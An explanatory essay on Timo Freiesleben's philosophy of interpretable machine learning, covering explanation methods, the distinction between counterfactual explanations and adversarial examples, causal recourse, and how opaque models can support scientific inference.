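# Timo Freiesleben's philosophy of interpretable machine learning and robustness

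## Timo Freiesleben's research and the machine learning terms it uses

Timo Freiesleben is a philosopher of machine learning at the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy (MCMP), a research centre at LMU Munich. Machine learning is the practice of fitting a mathematical model to data so that it predicts new cases well. People in the field often use words like "interpretable", "robust" and "explanation" without saying exactly what they mean. In much of his work, Freiesleben tries to define such words precisely enough that people can argue about the definitions.

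Freiesleben studied mathematics in Tübingen, then logic and philosophy of science in Munich. According to his CV, he was a doctoral student at LMU from October 2019 to May 2023, with a thesis called *What Does Explainable AI Explain?* From October 2022 he was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Tübingen, where he worked with the philosopher Thomas Grote. His personal homepage still lists that post, but his newer LMU page lists him in Tom Sterkenburg's project on the epistemology of machine learning, *From Bias to Knowledge*. He works there on benchmarking, according to the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy (MCMP).

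Freiesleben says his research mainly asks how machine learning affects science and its aims, such as explanation, and what the conceptual foundations of machine learning itself are, if it is to count as a science. He combines conceptual analysis with mathematical modelling, and he worries that without precise definitions the field "risks remaining mere engineering". His work includes a 2022 paper that distinguishes counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples, an account of "property descriptors" for drawing scientific conclusions from opaque models, a theory of robustness written with Grote, and research on what can be concluded from benchmark scores.

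### Supervised learning

Most of this work concerns supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns to predict one quantity from others by going through examples that contain both. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a researcher who has data on students in Portuguese schools, including their grades, age and parents' education. She wants to predict a student's mathematics grade, on a scale from 0 to 20. This grade is the target, Y, and the attributes she predicts it from are the features, X. A model is a function f that takes a student's features and returns a predicted grade.

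Her first model uses a single feature, the grade in Portuguese:

predicted mathematics grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

The 12.55 is the average Portuguese grade. A student with a 15 in Portuguese gets a predicted mathematics grade of about 12.35. A loss function measures the error in a prediction. For numerical targets, it is usually the squared difference between the predicted and actual values, which is about 2.7 if the student's actual mathematics grade is 14. The learning algorithm produces the values 10.46 and 0.77 because they give the straight line with the smallest average loss on the data it learns from.

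A low loss on those data proves little, though, since a flexible enough model can simply memorise the students in them. So the researcher splits her data. She fits the model on one part, the training data, and keeps the rest aside as test data. The average loss on the test data is the test error:

test error = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

The sum runs over the n students in the test data. The straight line has a test error of 16.0, which amounts to a typical miss of four grade points. When the researcher fits a neural network with three layers to all the available features, the test error falls to 8.9, a typical miss of about three points. (Some of that gain probably comes from the extra features and not from the network, since the line had only one feature to work with.)

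The test error is a good guide to the model's error on future students only if they resemble the students in the test data. The standard assumption is that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every student, past or future, is an independent draw from one fixed probability distribution. Under that assumption, the test error is a fair estimate of the model's error on new students. If a school in another country uses the model, or the ministry changes the exam, the distribution changes. This is called distribution shift, and the model's error on the new students may then differ from the test error of 8.9.

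### Opacity and the methods against it

The straight line is easy to interpret because one more point in Portuguese goes with 0.77 more points in mathematics. The network's formula, by contrast, is a chain of matrix multiplications with simple nonlinear functions in between. A large weight in the first matrix may raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights. The researcher can print out every number in the network and still not know how the Portuguese grade affects the prediction. This is what people mean when they call large models opaque, or "black boxes".

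Interpretable machine learning (IML), also known as explainable AI or XAI, is the set of methods for describing how a trained model behaves. Some examine individual weights or units. Many others only feed the model inputs and record its outputs.

Partial dependence is a method of the latter kind, and it describes a whole model. The researcher sets the Portuguese grade of every student in her data to 8, leaves their other features alone, and averages the network's predictions. She does the same for 9, for 10 and so on, and plots the averages. For a feature j and a value v:

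PDⱼ(v) = (1/n) Σ f(v, the other features of student i)

The curve shows how the average prediction changes with the Portuguese grade. One drawback is that the procedure assigns a 20 in Portuguese even to students who are failing everything else, so the average includes predictions for combinations of grades that no real student has.

Shapley values describe a single prediction. They come from game theory, as a rule for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players, and here the features are the players. Take an invented student for whom the model predicts a 14, while its average prediction over all students is 10. There are four points to divide between two features, the Portuguese grade and weekly study hours. With only the Portuguese grade known, the expected prediction is 13. With only the study hours known, it is 12. So the Portuguese grade adds 3 points if it comes in first (from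 10 to 13) and 2 if it comes in second (from 12 to 14), and its Shapley value is the average, 2.5. Study hours get 1.5 by the same reasoning, and the two values add up to the 4 points. For p features the general formula is

φⱼ = (1/p) Σ [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)] / C(p−1, |S|)

where S runs over all sets of features that leave out j, v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known, and C(p−1, |S|) counts the sets of the same size as S. Thirty features have more than a billion subsets, so in practice software approximates the sum.

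### The model and the phenomenon

Both methods describe the model, but they may not describe the students, and most of Freiesleben's arguments depend on this distinction. He uses the word "phenomenon" for the real-world process that the data come from. Here the phenomenon is whatever makes some students do better at mathematics than others, and the model is a function fitted to records of it.

The gap between describing a model and describing the world can be large even when the model is perfect. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a case with two features in which X₁ = Y − X₂, and X₂ is independent of the target Y. For example, Y could be an object's true weight, X₁ the reading on a kitchen scale, and X₂ the random amount by which the scale reads too low. The best possible model, f = X₁ + X₂, always predicts the weight exactly. Its partial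 dependence curve for X₂ is a straight line with slope 1, because raising X₂ while holding X₁ fixed raises the prediction by the same amount. The curve describes the model correctly, but it would be a mistake to read it as a finding about weights, because the offset X₂ on its own carries no information about the weight.

A feature like the offset, which helps the prediction only by removing irrelevant variation from another feature, is called a suppressor. Suppressors occur in ordinary problems. For example, a disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age, and a good model may still use age because normal blood pressure rises with it. Haufe and colleagues report that many popular methods, including Shapley values, assign importance to suppressors, although the result for Shapley values can depend on how v(S) is computed.

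Whether the slope-1 line is a mistake depends on why someone is analysing the model. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two reasons. An auditor wants to find bugs or check whether the model breaks a law, so she cares about what the model does, even on inputs that would never occur. For an auditor of the kitchen-scale model, the line is therefore the right answer. A scientist wants to learn about the phenomenon, so she can use only those properties of the model that correspond to something in the phenomenon. Freiesleben and colleagues say that auditing should come first, because the scientist has to trust the model, while the auditor starts out distrusting it.

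Freiesleben's book with Christoph Molnar, *Supervised Machine Learning for Science* (2024), builds on the same distinction. It argues that scientists are justified in using machine learning, but not when low test error is all that counts. They also need interpretability, causal reasoning, uncertainty estimates and domain knowledge. The book collects techniques for adding these, most of which already exist but are scattered.

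### "Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!"

If one and the same plot can be right for an auditor and misleading for a scientist, then whoever invents a method ought to say what it is for. Freiesleben and the statistician Gunnar König complain in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) that this mostly doesn't happen. Researchers keep proposing explanation techniques without clarifying their purpose, they write, and advertise them with "ever more fancy-looking heatmaps" (pictures that colour the parts of an input by their supposed importance) or with benchmarks that only seem relevant. They list eight misconceptions behind this:

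1. Explanation methods need no purpose.
2. There is one best method for everything.
3. A benchmark for explanations can do without a ground truth, meaning a right answer, fixed independently, to score the explanations against.
4. People should get the explanations they find intuitive. The trouble is that an explanation chosen to please can build trust in a model that doesn't deserve it.
5. Today's neural networks happen to learn human concepts, so that single units stand for things like wheels or faces.
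6. Every XAI paper needs a study with human subjects.
7. XAI methods can be wrong.
8. Probing a model with unrealistic inputs is a good way to stay true to the model.

As a remedy, they propose that researchers start with a purpose and derive the benchmark from it. They also recommend that researchers state what they are explaining and what they are using to explain it, tell users how to interpret the output, and bring in expertise from other disciplines.

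Most of the list is hard to dispute once the model is distinguished from the phenomenon, but the last two items are more contentious. Unrealistic inputs are a real problem for a scientist, but Freiesleben and colleagues grant in their 2022 paper that an auditor may legitimately want to see how the model behaves on them. The claim that methods can't be wrong seems odd given the kitchen scale example. The reasoning is that a method computes whatever its formula defines, so any mistake lies in how people read the result. That is fair, but a method with a stated purpose, which Freiesleben and König ask for, can fail at that purpose. Haufe and colleagues test for this kind of failure. A method meant to find features associated with the target should give no credit to suppressors, but many do. It is probably better to say that a method can't be wrong only if it has no purpose, and that lacking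 one is a defect.

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the paper. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey of explanation methods for simulation models, repeats its complaint and its advice to decide on the purpose before the benchmark. Haufe and colleagues reach a similar diagnosis by their own reasoning. They point out that the inventors of LIME, a widely used method for explaining single predictions, never defined which features it would be correct to highlight, so the algorithm itself became the definition of importance.

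The disagreement is mostly about what should follow. In *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, Biecek and Samek (2024) also reject the search for one best method and the demand that every new method come with a user study. But they conclude that the field needs many more methods, for developers who want to find faults in their models and don't yet know what faults to look for. They are also wary of ground truth, because a heatmap that misses the tumour a radiologist marked may accurately show that the model relies on the wrong part of the image. This is a good objection to scoring explanations against human annotations, but a weaker one to using the synthetic data that Haufe and colleagues recommend, where the designer of the data knows which features are related to the target. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) traces the field's troubles to five false assumptions and calls for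 a change of paradigm, which is more radical than the repairs Freiesleben and König want.

The best numbers on how common methods without a purpose are come from *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. In 77% of the papers the main contribution was a new method, and only 11% formally defined interpretability or explainability. These figures appear to support the complaint that methods lack a purpose, although 76% of the papers also claimed some concrete use, such as debugging a model. Most authors therefore mention a purpose of some sort, but they rarely define it well enough for anyone to check whether the method achieves it. The 11% figure needs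 some care, because a paper can state a clear purpose without a mathematical definition of explainability. The researchers also checked only 25 of the language model's answers by hand, and agreed with 88% of them.

The same team surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and about three quarters said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. The methods may have helped, but people who can't tell a good explanation from a bad one are not well placed to judge that. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the counterfactual explanation as an example of a type that does have a precise objective. It identifies the smallest change to an input that would alter the model's prediction.

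## How counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples

Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan application. A counterfactual explanation might tell the applicant that with €5,000 more in salary and one outstanding loan fewer, she would have got the money. An adversarial example is an input that looks like ordinary data but fools the model, such as a 3-D printed turtle that an image classifier takes for a rifle. The first is supposed to help people and the second is an attack, but the same calculation can produce both:

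minimise over x′: d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y_des)

Here x is the original input, x′ is a candidate to replace it, f is the model, and y_des is the desired output, for example "approved". The distance d measures how far x′ is from x, and d′ measures how far f(x′) is from y_des. The weight λ sets how much d′ counts relative to d. A solution is an input close to x for which the model gives the desired output or one close to it.

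Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions and called an adversarial input "a counterfactual by a different name". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, went further and described the two as formally equivalent, then asked why one explains a decision while the other only baffles people. Freiesleben, in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2021, published in *Minds and Machines* in 2022), replies that two kinds of object can solve the same problem and still be different. The peaks and valleys of a smooth curve, for example, are different even though both have slope zero.

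### The definitions

Freiesleben fixes a model f, an input x and a distance d, and then defines five terms:

- An **alternative** to x is an input x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- An **ε-alternative** is an alternative with d(x, x′) < ε, where ε is a positive number that someone has to choose.
- A **counterfactual** is an alternative at the smallest possible distance from x.
- An input is **misclassified** if the model's output for it differs from its true label, which usually comes from human experts.
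- An **adversarial** is an ε-alternative that is misclassified.

Counterfactuals and adversarials are both mathematical objects. A counterfactual explanation presents a counterfactual in a form that a person can understand, and an adversarial example depicts an adversarial.

Take an invented bank whose model approves an applicant if her income in thousands plus twice her number of pets is at least 40. (Perhaps people with pets repaid more often in the bank's old data.) In truth, an applicant is creditworthy exactly when her income is at least 40. Our applicant has an income of 36 and no pets, so the model rejects her. She could get approved in at least three ways:

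| Change | Distance as the plain sum of changes | Distance if each pet counts 3 | Is she now creditworthy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two more pets | 2 | 6 | No |
| One more pet and 2 more income | 3 | 5 | No |
| 4 more income | 4 | 4 | Yes |

If distance is the plain sum of the changes, the counterfactual is having two more pets. This is also an adversarial example for any ε above 2, because the model now approves someone who isn't creditworthy. If each pet counts 3, the counterfactual becomes the income rise of 4, which the model classifies correctly. Adding two pets still fools the bank, but it is an adversarial example only for ε above 6.

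### The argument from a perfect classifier

Freiesleben's main argument that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are different starts from a model that gives the right output for every input that has one. As long as the model doesn't give every input the same output, every input has others that the model classifies differently, and the nearest of these is a counterfactual. For an image of a 3, the counterfactual might be a similar-looking 9. An adversarial example has to be misclassified, and this model never misclassifies anything, so it has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples.

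I think the argument works if "adversarial" has its usual sense. It wouldn't work if the word covered whatever an attack algorithm returns, but that would be an odd usage, because a correctly classified input is useless to an attacker. The step to "the nearest of them" also has a small gap. If income can take any value, an approved applicant with an income of 45 and no pets has no nearest rejected alternative, because 39.9 is closer than 39.8, 39.99 is closer still, and so on. Counting income in whole cents fixes this.

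The second difference is that a counterfactual has to be as close as possible to the original input, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough. The requirement comes from the philosopher David Lewis, for whom "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world where S holds. Freiesleben defends it with the example of a woman rejected by a bank whose model ignores gender. Suppose the nearest alternative that would be accepted has a higher salary, and a slightly more distant one has the same higher salary but also changes her gender to male. If the bank gives her the second alternative, she will think that being a woman was part of the reason for her rejection. When distance is a sum of changes, requiring the nearest alternative prevents this, because removing a change that doesn't affect the decision always brings the alternative closer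 to the original input.

Attackers don't have the same reason to stay as close as possible to the original input. An adversarial example further from the decision boundary (the line where the model's output flips) often works on other models too. Freiesleben considers this difference in closeness less important than misclassification. A counterfactual that is close, but not the closest possible, may still have some value as an explanation, whereas an input that the model classifies correctly doesn't count as an adversarial example.

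People may learn very little about a model from even the closest alternative. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if the set of models that could have produced it is less complex than the set considered possible beforehand. They prove that counterfactual explanations are not informative if all one knows is that the model is some differentiable function, but are informative if one knows that it is Lipschitz-continuous, which limits how fast its output can change as the input changes. Choosing the closest alternative therefore prevents one kind of misleading explanation, but people who want to learn about the model in general need to know more than the counterfactual.

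### Aims, presentation and data type

Freiesleben wants a definition that distinguishes counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples without depending on what anyone intends to do with the input, because the goals overlap. A person can ask for a counterfactual to learn how to cheat, and an attacker may want realistic inputs because they are harder to detect. Other researchers had drawn the distinction differently. Wachter and colleagues criticised work on adversarial examples for using distance measures that favour tiny changes to many variables over changes to a few that a person could understand. More generally, one might say that explainers want clarity while attackers want to go unnoticed, and *Countering Overfitting with Counterfactual Examples* (2025) still separates the two by their goals.

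Similarly, he accepts that explanations display the change while attacks hide it, but says this difference concerns how someone presents an input. Even if the bank printed "two more pets" in its letter to the applicant, the model would still be wrong about her.

Browne and Swift have the most interesting rival account. They think the difference depends on whether the features mean anything to people. "Your income was too low" explains something because we know what income is, but "pixel 4,012 was too red" doesn't. They also have good replies to Wachter and colleagues. Changing only a few variables can't be enough to make something an explanation, because changing a single pixel can often fool an image classifier. Adversarial images can also exist in the real world, since people have printed them and fooled classifiers with photographs of the prints.

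Freiesleben uses counterexamples to show that data type can't define the difference between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples. Researchers have built attacks on tables of meaningful features by changing the ones that experts consider irrelevant, and others have produced what seem to be meaningful counterfactual explanations for images. But Browne and Swift were asking why some counterfactuals fail to explain, and their answer to that seems right. Freiesleben's own definition of a counterfactual explanation requires a presentation that a person can understand, so it also depends on meaning.

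Freiesleben also explains why the formula tends to produce explanations for tabular data and attacks for images. He argues that training images fill only a tiny part of the enormous space of possible images, and that images of different classes lie far apart. The nearest image with a different output is therefore probably unlike anything the model has learned from, so the model's output for it is unreliable. Tabular data has fewer features, with simpler dependencies between them, and researchers often add constraints that keep x′ realistic. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) report in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* that standard gradient-based methods for image counterfactuals are still prone to produce adversarial examples.

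### Problems with the true label

Freiesleben's account depends on true labels, which he admits are often expensive or unknown. A bank, for example, never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. In other cases there may be no true label at all. Browne and Swift argue that when an institution uses a model to make decisions about loans, jobs or bail, there is no truth independent of the decision. This seems too strong for loans, because people do repay or default, but it is more plausible for whether someone is "a good hire". Freiesleben accepts that, on his account, an input without a true label can't be an adversarial example.

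Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*, adopt his definition and have a panel of human experts supply the labels. This makes the definition usable, though the bank can consult the panel on only a limited number of cases. The experts can also make mistakes, so "misclassified" here means that the panel disagrees with the model, which is a weaker claim than that the model is wrong.

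Freiesleben also sketches a definition that doesn't need labels, in which an adversarial is a small change to causally irrelevant features that unjustly changes the output. This definition gives the right result for the two pets in the invented bank. It works whenever the model was right about the original input, because changing an irrelevant feature doesn't change the correct output, so any new output must be wrong. But it doesn't cover every adversarial. Suppose another model approves anyone with an income of at least 39. Raising the applicant's income from 36 to 39 changes the one feature that matters, so the definition excludes this case, even though the model wrongly approves someone who isn't creditworthy. The definition also requires causal knowledge that people rarely have, and Freiesleben doubts that causal models are suitable for describing pixels.

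Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, avoid the problem by using only the size of the change. Their training method searches for counterfactuals step by step, and treats an input from partway through the search as adversarial if no feature has changed by more than a set amount. They acknowledge that this departs from Freiesleben's criterion, but the search produces these adversarial examples with almost no extra computation. On seven of nine datasets, the trained models gave significantly more plausible counterfactuals by one of two measures. But size is only a proxy for misclassification, since an applicant who goes from 39.5 to 40 has changed very little and has really become creditworthy.

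Freiesleben's own summary also conflicts with his definitions. He says that adversarials can be seen as special cases of "(more distal) misclassified counterfactuals", but he defines a counterfactual as the nearest alternative, so it can't be more distal. Neither class contains the other. If each pet adds 3 to the distance, the income rise of 4 is a counterfactual but not an adversarial, while one pet plus 2 more income is an adversarial (for ε above 5) but not a counterfactual. He should have said that both are kinds of alternative. This matters a little because others have repeated the looser version. Altmeyer and colleagues, for example, credit him with showing that adversarial examples are a subset of counterfactual explanations.

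### What the algorithms return

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compare the methods that people use to find the two. They take the method of Wachter and colleagues and two well-known attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, and assume that near x the model's score is roughly linear, f(x) = w·x + b, with the decision boundary at a score of 0. The step that each method takes away from x then simplifies to:

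- Wachter and colleagues: (s − f(x)) / (λ + ‖w‖²) · w
- DeepFool: −f(x) / ‖w‖² · w
- Carlini-Wagner: c · w

Here s is the target score, c is a setting of the attack, and λ now multiplies the distance between inputs, unlike in the formula above. All three methods move x in the direction w, straight towards the boundary, and differ only in how far they move it. If s is 0 and λ is close to 0, the first two steps are practically the same, and a suitable c makes the third match them. For other settings, Pawelczyk and colleagues prove upper limits on the distance between the solutions. These limits are tighter when the score of x is close to s.

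They also compare two methods that use a generative model to keep x′ realistic. One, C-CHVAE, looks for counterfactuals, and the other looks for "natural" adversarial examples. The two methods have the same objective if they use the same generative model and there are no protected features.

The experiments use the Adult dataset (48,842 people, used to predict who earns over $50,000), COMPAS (10,000 defendants released on bail) and German Credit (1,000 applicants). All solutions stayed within the theoretical limits. On Adult and COMPAS, Pawelczyk and colleagues also ranked the features by how much each method changes them, and compared the rankings. The average rank correlation was 0.88 to 1.00 between methods of the same family (those that follow the model's gradient, or those that use a generative model), and 0.57 to 0.86 across families. To make the comparison fair, they let every feature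 change, including ones a person can't act on, such as age.

None of this refutes Freiesleben, because it compares the outputs of algorithms without checking whether the model classifies them correctly. An attack algorithm can return a correctly classified input, and an explanation algorithm can return an adversarial example. Leemann and colleagues do check, and find that the choice of model and distance measure often matters more than whether the algorithm came from the literature on attacks or on recourse, meaning advice on how to get a better decision. One would expect this if being adversarial is a property of the input and not of the method that found it.

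Freiesleben also predicted that the two fields would merge. Counterfactual training is one sign of this, and *ATEX-CF* (2026) is another. *ATEX-CF* describes a method for explaining the outputs of graph neural networks. The method combines the usual deletion of existing connections with a technique from adversarial attacks, searching for new connections that would change the output.

Pawelczyk and colleagues end by asking whether decision makers who give out counterfactual explanations are tricking their own models. The invented bank would be doing so if it used the plain distance, because it would be telling people to get pets.

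### Advice that improves the applicant

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, try to design recourse that avoids this. They distinguish acceptance, where the model's decision changes, from improvement, where the thing the model is trying to predict changes. One of their examples is a hospital that uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. Cough drops may get a visitor past the model without making her any less infectious, so advising her to take them would only help her game the model. Vaccination, by contrast, lowers the actual risk.

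Their method looks for the cheapest action a that makes a good outcome likely enough:

minimise cost(a, x) subject to P(Y = 1 after the action | do(a), x) ≥ γ̄

Y = 1 is the good outcome in the world, such as not being infected. do(a) means that someone carries out the action, rather than merely being observed with those features, and γ̄ is the probability of improvement that the user asks for. Ordinary counterfactual explanations and an earlier method called causal recourse use the model's prediction in place of Y in this formula.

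König and colleagues prove that if the model's average score after the action equals the probability of improvement γ, and people with scores above t are accepted, then the probability of acceptance is at least (γ − t)/(1 − t). This is because accepted people have scores of at most 1 and rejected people have scores of at most t, so the average can be high only if most people are accepted. With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the probability of acceptance is at least 90%.

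In simulations with known causes, ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse produced almost no improvement wherever people could easily game the model. Both methods recommended that people who wanted a programming job change only their profile on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Improvement-focused causal recourse (ICR) recommended getting a degree or more experience, which takes more effort. Its advice also held up much better when another model with a similar test error made the decision.

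ICR requires causal knowledge. The version that tailors advice to an individual needs a full structural causal model, a set of equations for how each variable arises from its causes. A version based on groups of similar people needs only a graph of what causes what, but it assumes that there are no unobserved common causes. König and colleagues concede that such models and graphs are rarely available. They also say that ICR is unsuitable for contesting a decision. That seems right, and it means that adversarial counterfactuals have a legitimate use. For example, a rejected applicant who learns that owning two more pets would have led to approval has good grounds for a complaint, even though getting more pets would be bad advice.

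### Advice that stays valid

Even honest advice can stop working once many people follow it. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025), König, Fokkema and colleagues, including Freiesleben, study what happens when the bank or employer retrains its model on data that include these people. They call advice performatively valid if, whatever share of the new data these people make up, the best retrained model still accepts everyone whom the original model would have accepted after they followed the advice.

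They prove that, if there are no unobserved common causes, advice can become invalid only if it tells people to change an effect of the target or if such an effect influences who gets which advice. GitHub activity, for example, is an effect of being a good programmer, not a cause. In the first case, if thousands of applicants install a tool that fakes daily activity, the activity stops being a sign of skill and the next model no longer uses it.

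The second is more surprising, because it can undermine even advice that concerns only causes. In their example, half of the applicants have a degree. Applicants' autonomy, which the employer can't see, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and people without one if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among people without one, only the qualified are. The model accepts anyone who is more likely than not to be qualified, so it accepts people with degrees, 55% of whom are qualified. It rejects people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, whose autonomy is at most 0.55.

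Now the rejected applicants all get degrees. Only the roughly 18% with autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55 become qualified. If the previously rejected applicants make up a fifth of the new data, the share of qualified people among those with a degree and GitHub activity falls to about 43%, and the retrained model rejects everyone in that group, including the people who had degrees from the start.

This looks bad for improvement-focused advice, but how bad depends on the version of ICR. Individualised ICR would use the 18% figure, so it wouldn't recommend the degree if the user required at least a 50% chance of improvement. The group-based version would use the 55% figure and might recommend it.

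König and colleagues give two conditions, either of which guarantees that advice is valid if it doesn't intervene on effects. In the first, the unobserved influences are drawn again before the second decision, as with a patient's mood on another day. In the second, they stay the same, and the features are as informative about them after the action as before. Many simple models meet the second condition, including linear ones with additive noise. The guarantee covers ICR but not counterfactual explanations or causal recourse.

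In the experiments, a third of the data used to retrain the model came from people who had followed the advice. In a case based on real college admissions data, the acceptance rate for people who followed ordinary counterfactuals or causal recourse fell by nearly 80%. For ICR, it didn't change in any setting. The researchers deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so these figures show how badly the advice can fail, not how often it fails in practice. Such conditions are not unusual, though, since faking activity on GitHub takes much less work than earning a master's degree.

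## How an opaque model can support scientific inference

Unlike a loan applicant, who wants to know what would change the model's decision, a scientist wants to know about the phenomenon, so she needs a reason to think that a fact about the model is also a fact about the world. Older scientific models come with such a reason because their parts represent parts of the phenomenon. In Newton's account of the Earth and the Moon, the variables stand for the two bodies, the equation for the attraction between them, and parameters such as the masses for their properties.

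Freiesleben and colleagues say a model has elementwise representation if every variable, relation and parameter in it stands for something in the phenomenon. Scientists usually achieve this by building the model by hand with a few variables, which they choose using background knowledge.

In the straight-line model for the Portuguese students, every part stands for something specific except the noise term, which covers whatever the line leaves out. The slope is 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.91. The value 10.46 is the expected mathematics grade of a student with an average Portuguese grade, with an interval of 10.05 to 10.88. The researcher can conclude directly from the slope that the two grades are strongly and positively associated. But the intervals assume that the relationship is a straight line. If it is curved, a single slope doesn't describe it properly, however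 precise the estimate.

The line had a test error of 16.0, and the neural network had 8.9. In the 2024 version of the paper, a linear model with all the features has a test error of 12.4, so about half of the improvement comes from the extra features. The other half comes from the network, and researchers who insist on a model with readable parts lose it.

### Whether single units represent anything

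The researcher wouldn't have to pay that price if the parts of a network stood for things after all. Some researchers think they do, and that one can find units in an image classifier for wheels, grass or cats' heads. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for saying that a part of a model represents a concept:

- **Coactivation:** the part becomes active when the input is an instance of the concept.
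- **Functional role:** removing or manipulating the part removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction.

Much of the popular evidence concerns only coactivation. In activation maximisation, researchers search for the input image that activates a unit most strongly. The same unit can yield images of cats' heads, the fronts of cars or the bodies of bees, depending on where the search starts. People also have to interpret these strange images, and they tend to find the human concepts they are looking for.

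Network dissection is more systematic. It compares the image regions that people have marked as showing a concept with the regions where a unit is most active. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover together. Its inventors counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the score exceeded 0.04, and even the best examples they show reach only about 0.3. In one network, up to 37 units counted as detectors for "airplane". In a follow-up study, removing units reduced performance on a class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case.

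Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm. This is a guess, because if the units are redundant, the network may perform well without a few of them but badly without all of them. His main conclusion holds even if the guess is wrong, since a concept that 37 units share does not belong to any single unit. He also cites experiments by Leavitt and Morcos, who trained networks to have fewer units that respond selectively to one class. This sometimes improved performance, while encouraging selectivity made it worse.

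Freiesleben still thinks that networks probably learn some human concepts, along with others that people don't use. He accepts evidence from testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method that looks at a whole layer of the network. TCAV records the layer's activations for images with and without a concept, and finds the direction that best separates the two groups. It then checks whether a step in that direction changes the prediction. Its inventors used it to find that a classifier uses the colour red to recognise fire engines. But if the example images are poorly chosen, the direction may represent the wrong concept. For instance, if basketballs are the only orange things in the images, the direction found for "basketball" may represent "orange" instead.

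Much later interpretability research has used the same approach. Sparse autoencoders, for example, are auxiliary networks that break a layer's activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers often test a direction by strengthening or suppressing it and observing the output, which is close to Freiesleben's test of functional role. This work is consistent with his view that researchers should not look for concepts in single units. It is harder to reconcile with the inference paper's claim that analysing single model elements "appears to be a hopeless enterprise", if that claim covers parts of any kind. Freiesleben's definition allows a part to be a combination of units, so a direction that passes both tests represents a concept, which makes the network partly readable.

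The case for scientific inference doesn't depend on how this turns out. The researcher couldn't learn how mathematics grades vary with Portuguese grades from even a complete list of the concepts in the grades network. She needs to know what the network's predictions stand for.

### What the whole model represents

Freiesleben and colleagues propose that a network represents aspects of the phenomenon only as a whole, which they call holistic representation. Their reason comes from statistical learning theory. Take all students with the same features x, and suppose a model predicts the grade c for each of them. Its average squared error is

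E[(Y − c)² | X = x] = Var(Y | X = x) + (E[Y | X = x] − c)²

The first term is the spread of the students' grades, which no choice of c can reduce. The second is zero when c is their average grade. The best possible model under squared loss, the optimal predictor m, therefore returns the average grade of students with those features: m(x) = E[Y | X = x]. Under other losses, the optimal predictor returns other properties of P(Y | X), the distribution of the target given the features. It returns the median for absolute error and the probability of every class for cross-entropy, a common loss for classification.

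The loss function and the data determine what an ideal model would represent, and a good real model approximates that ideal. Scientists can therefore use the real model to answer approximately the questions that the ideal model would let them answer exactly, without having to interpret the weights.

It is hard to know how good the approximation is. By the formula above, the network's error of 8.9 is the unavoidable spread plus the average squared distance between the network and the optimal predictor m, but the researcher can't tell from the test error how large each part is. If there were no unavoidable spread, the network would typically be about three grade points away from m. The real distance is surely smaller.

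### The school grades in five steps

The 2022 version of the paper turns this idea into a procedure with five steps. (The 2024 version merges the second and third.)

The researcher first formalises her question. She wants to know how language skills relate to mathematical skills, and she settles for the expected mathematics grade given the Portuguese grade, Q = E[Y | Xₚ].

Next, she establishes whether the optimal predictor could answer it, perhaps with some extra knowledge about the data. If it could, the question is identifiable. The optimal predictor gives the expected grade for a full set of features, so she has to average out all the features except the Portuguese grade, X₋ₚ:

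E[Y | Xₚ] = E[ E[Y | X] | Xₚ ] = E[ m(X) | Xₚ ]

The first equality is the tower rule: an average over a group equals the average of its subgroups' averages, weighted by their size. The weights are the extra knowledge she needs, namely P(X₋ₚ | Xₚ), the distribution of the other features among students with a given Portuguese grade. (One line of the 2022 version prints this the wrong way round.)

The third step turns the calculation into a method that she can apply to any model m̂:

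g(m̂)(xₚ) = E[ m̂(X) | Xₚ = xₚ ]

A property descriptor returns the answer to the question when applied to the optimal predictor. Freiesleben and colleagues also require it to be continuous, so that applying it to a model close to the optimal predictor gives an answer close to the right one.

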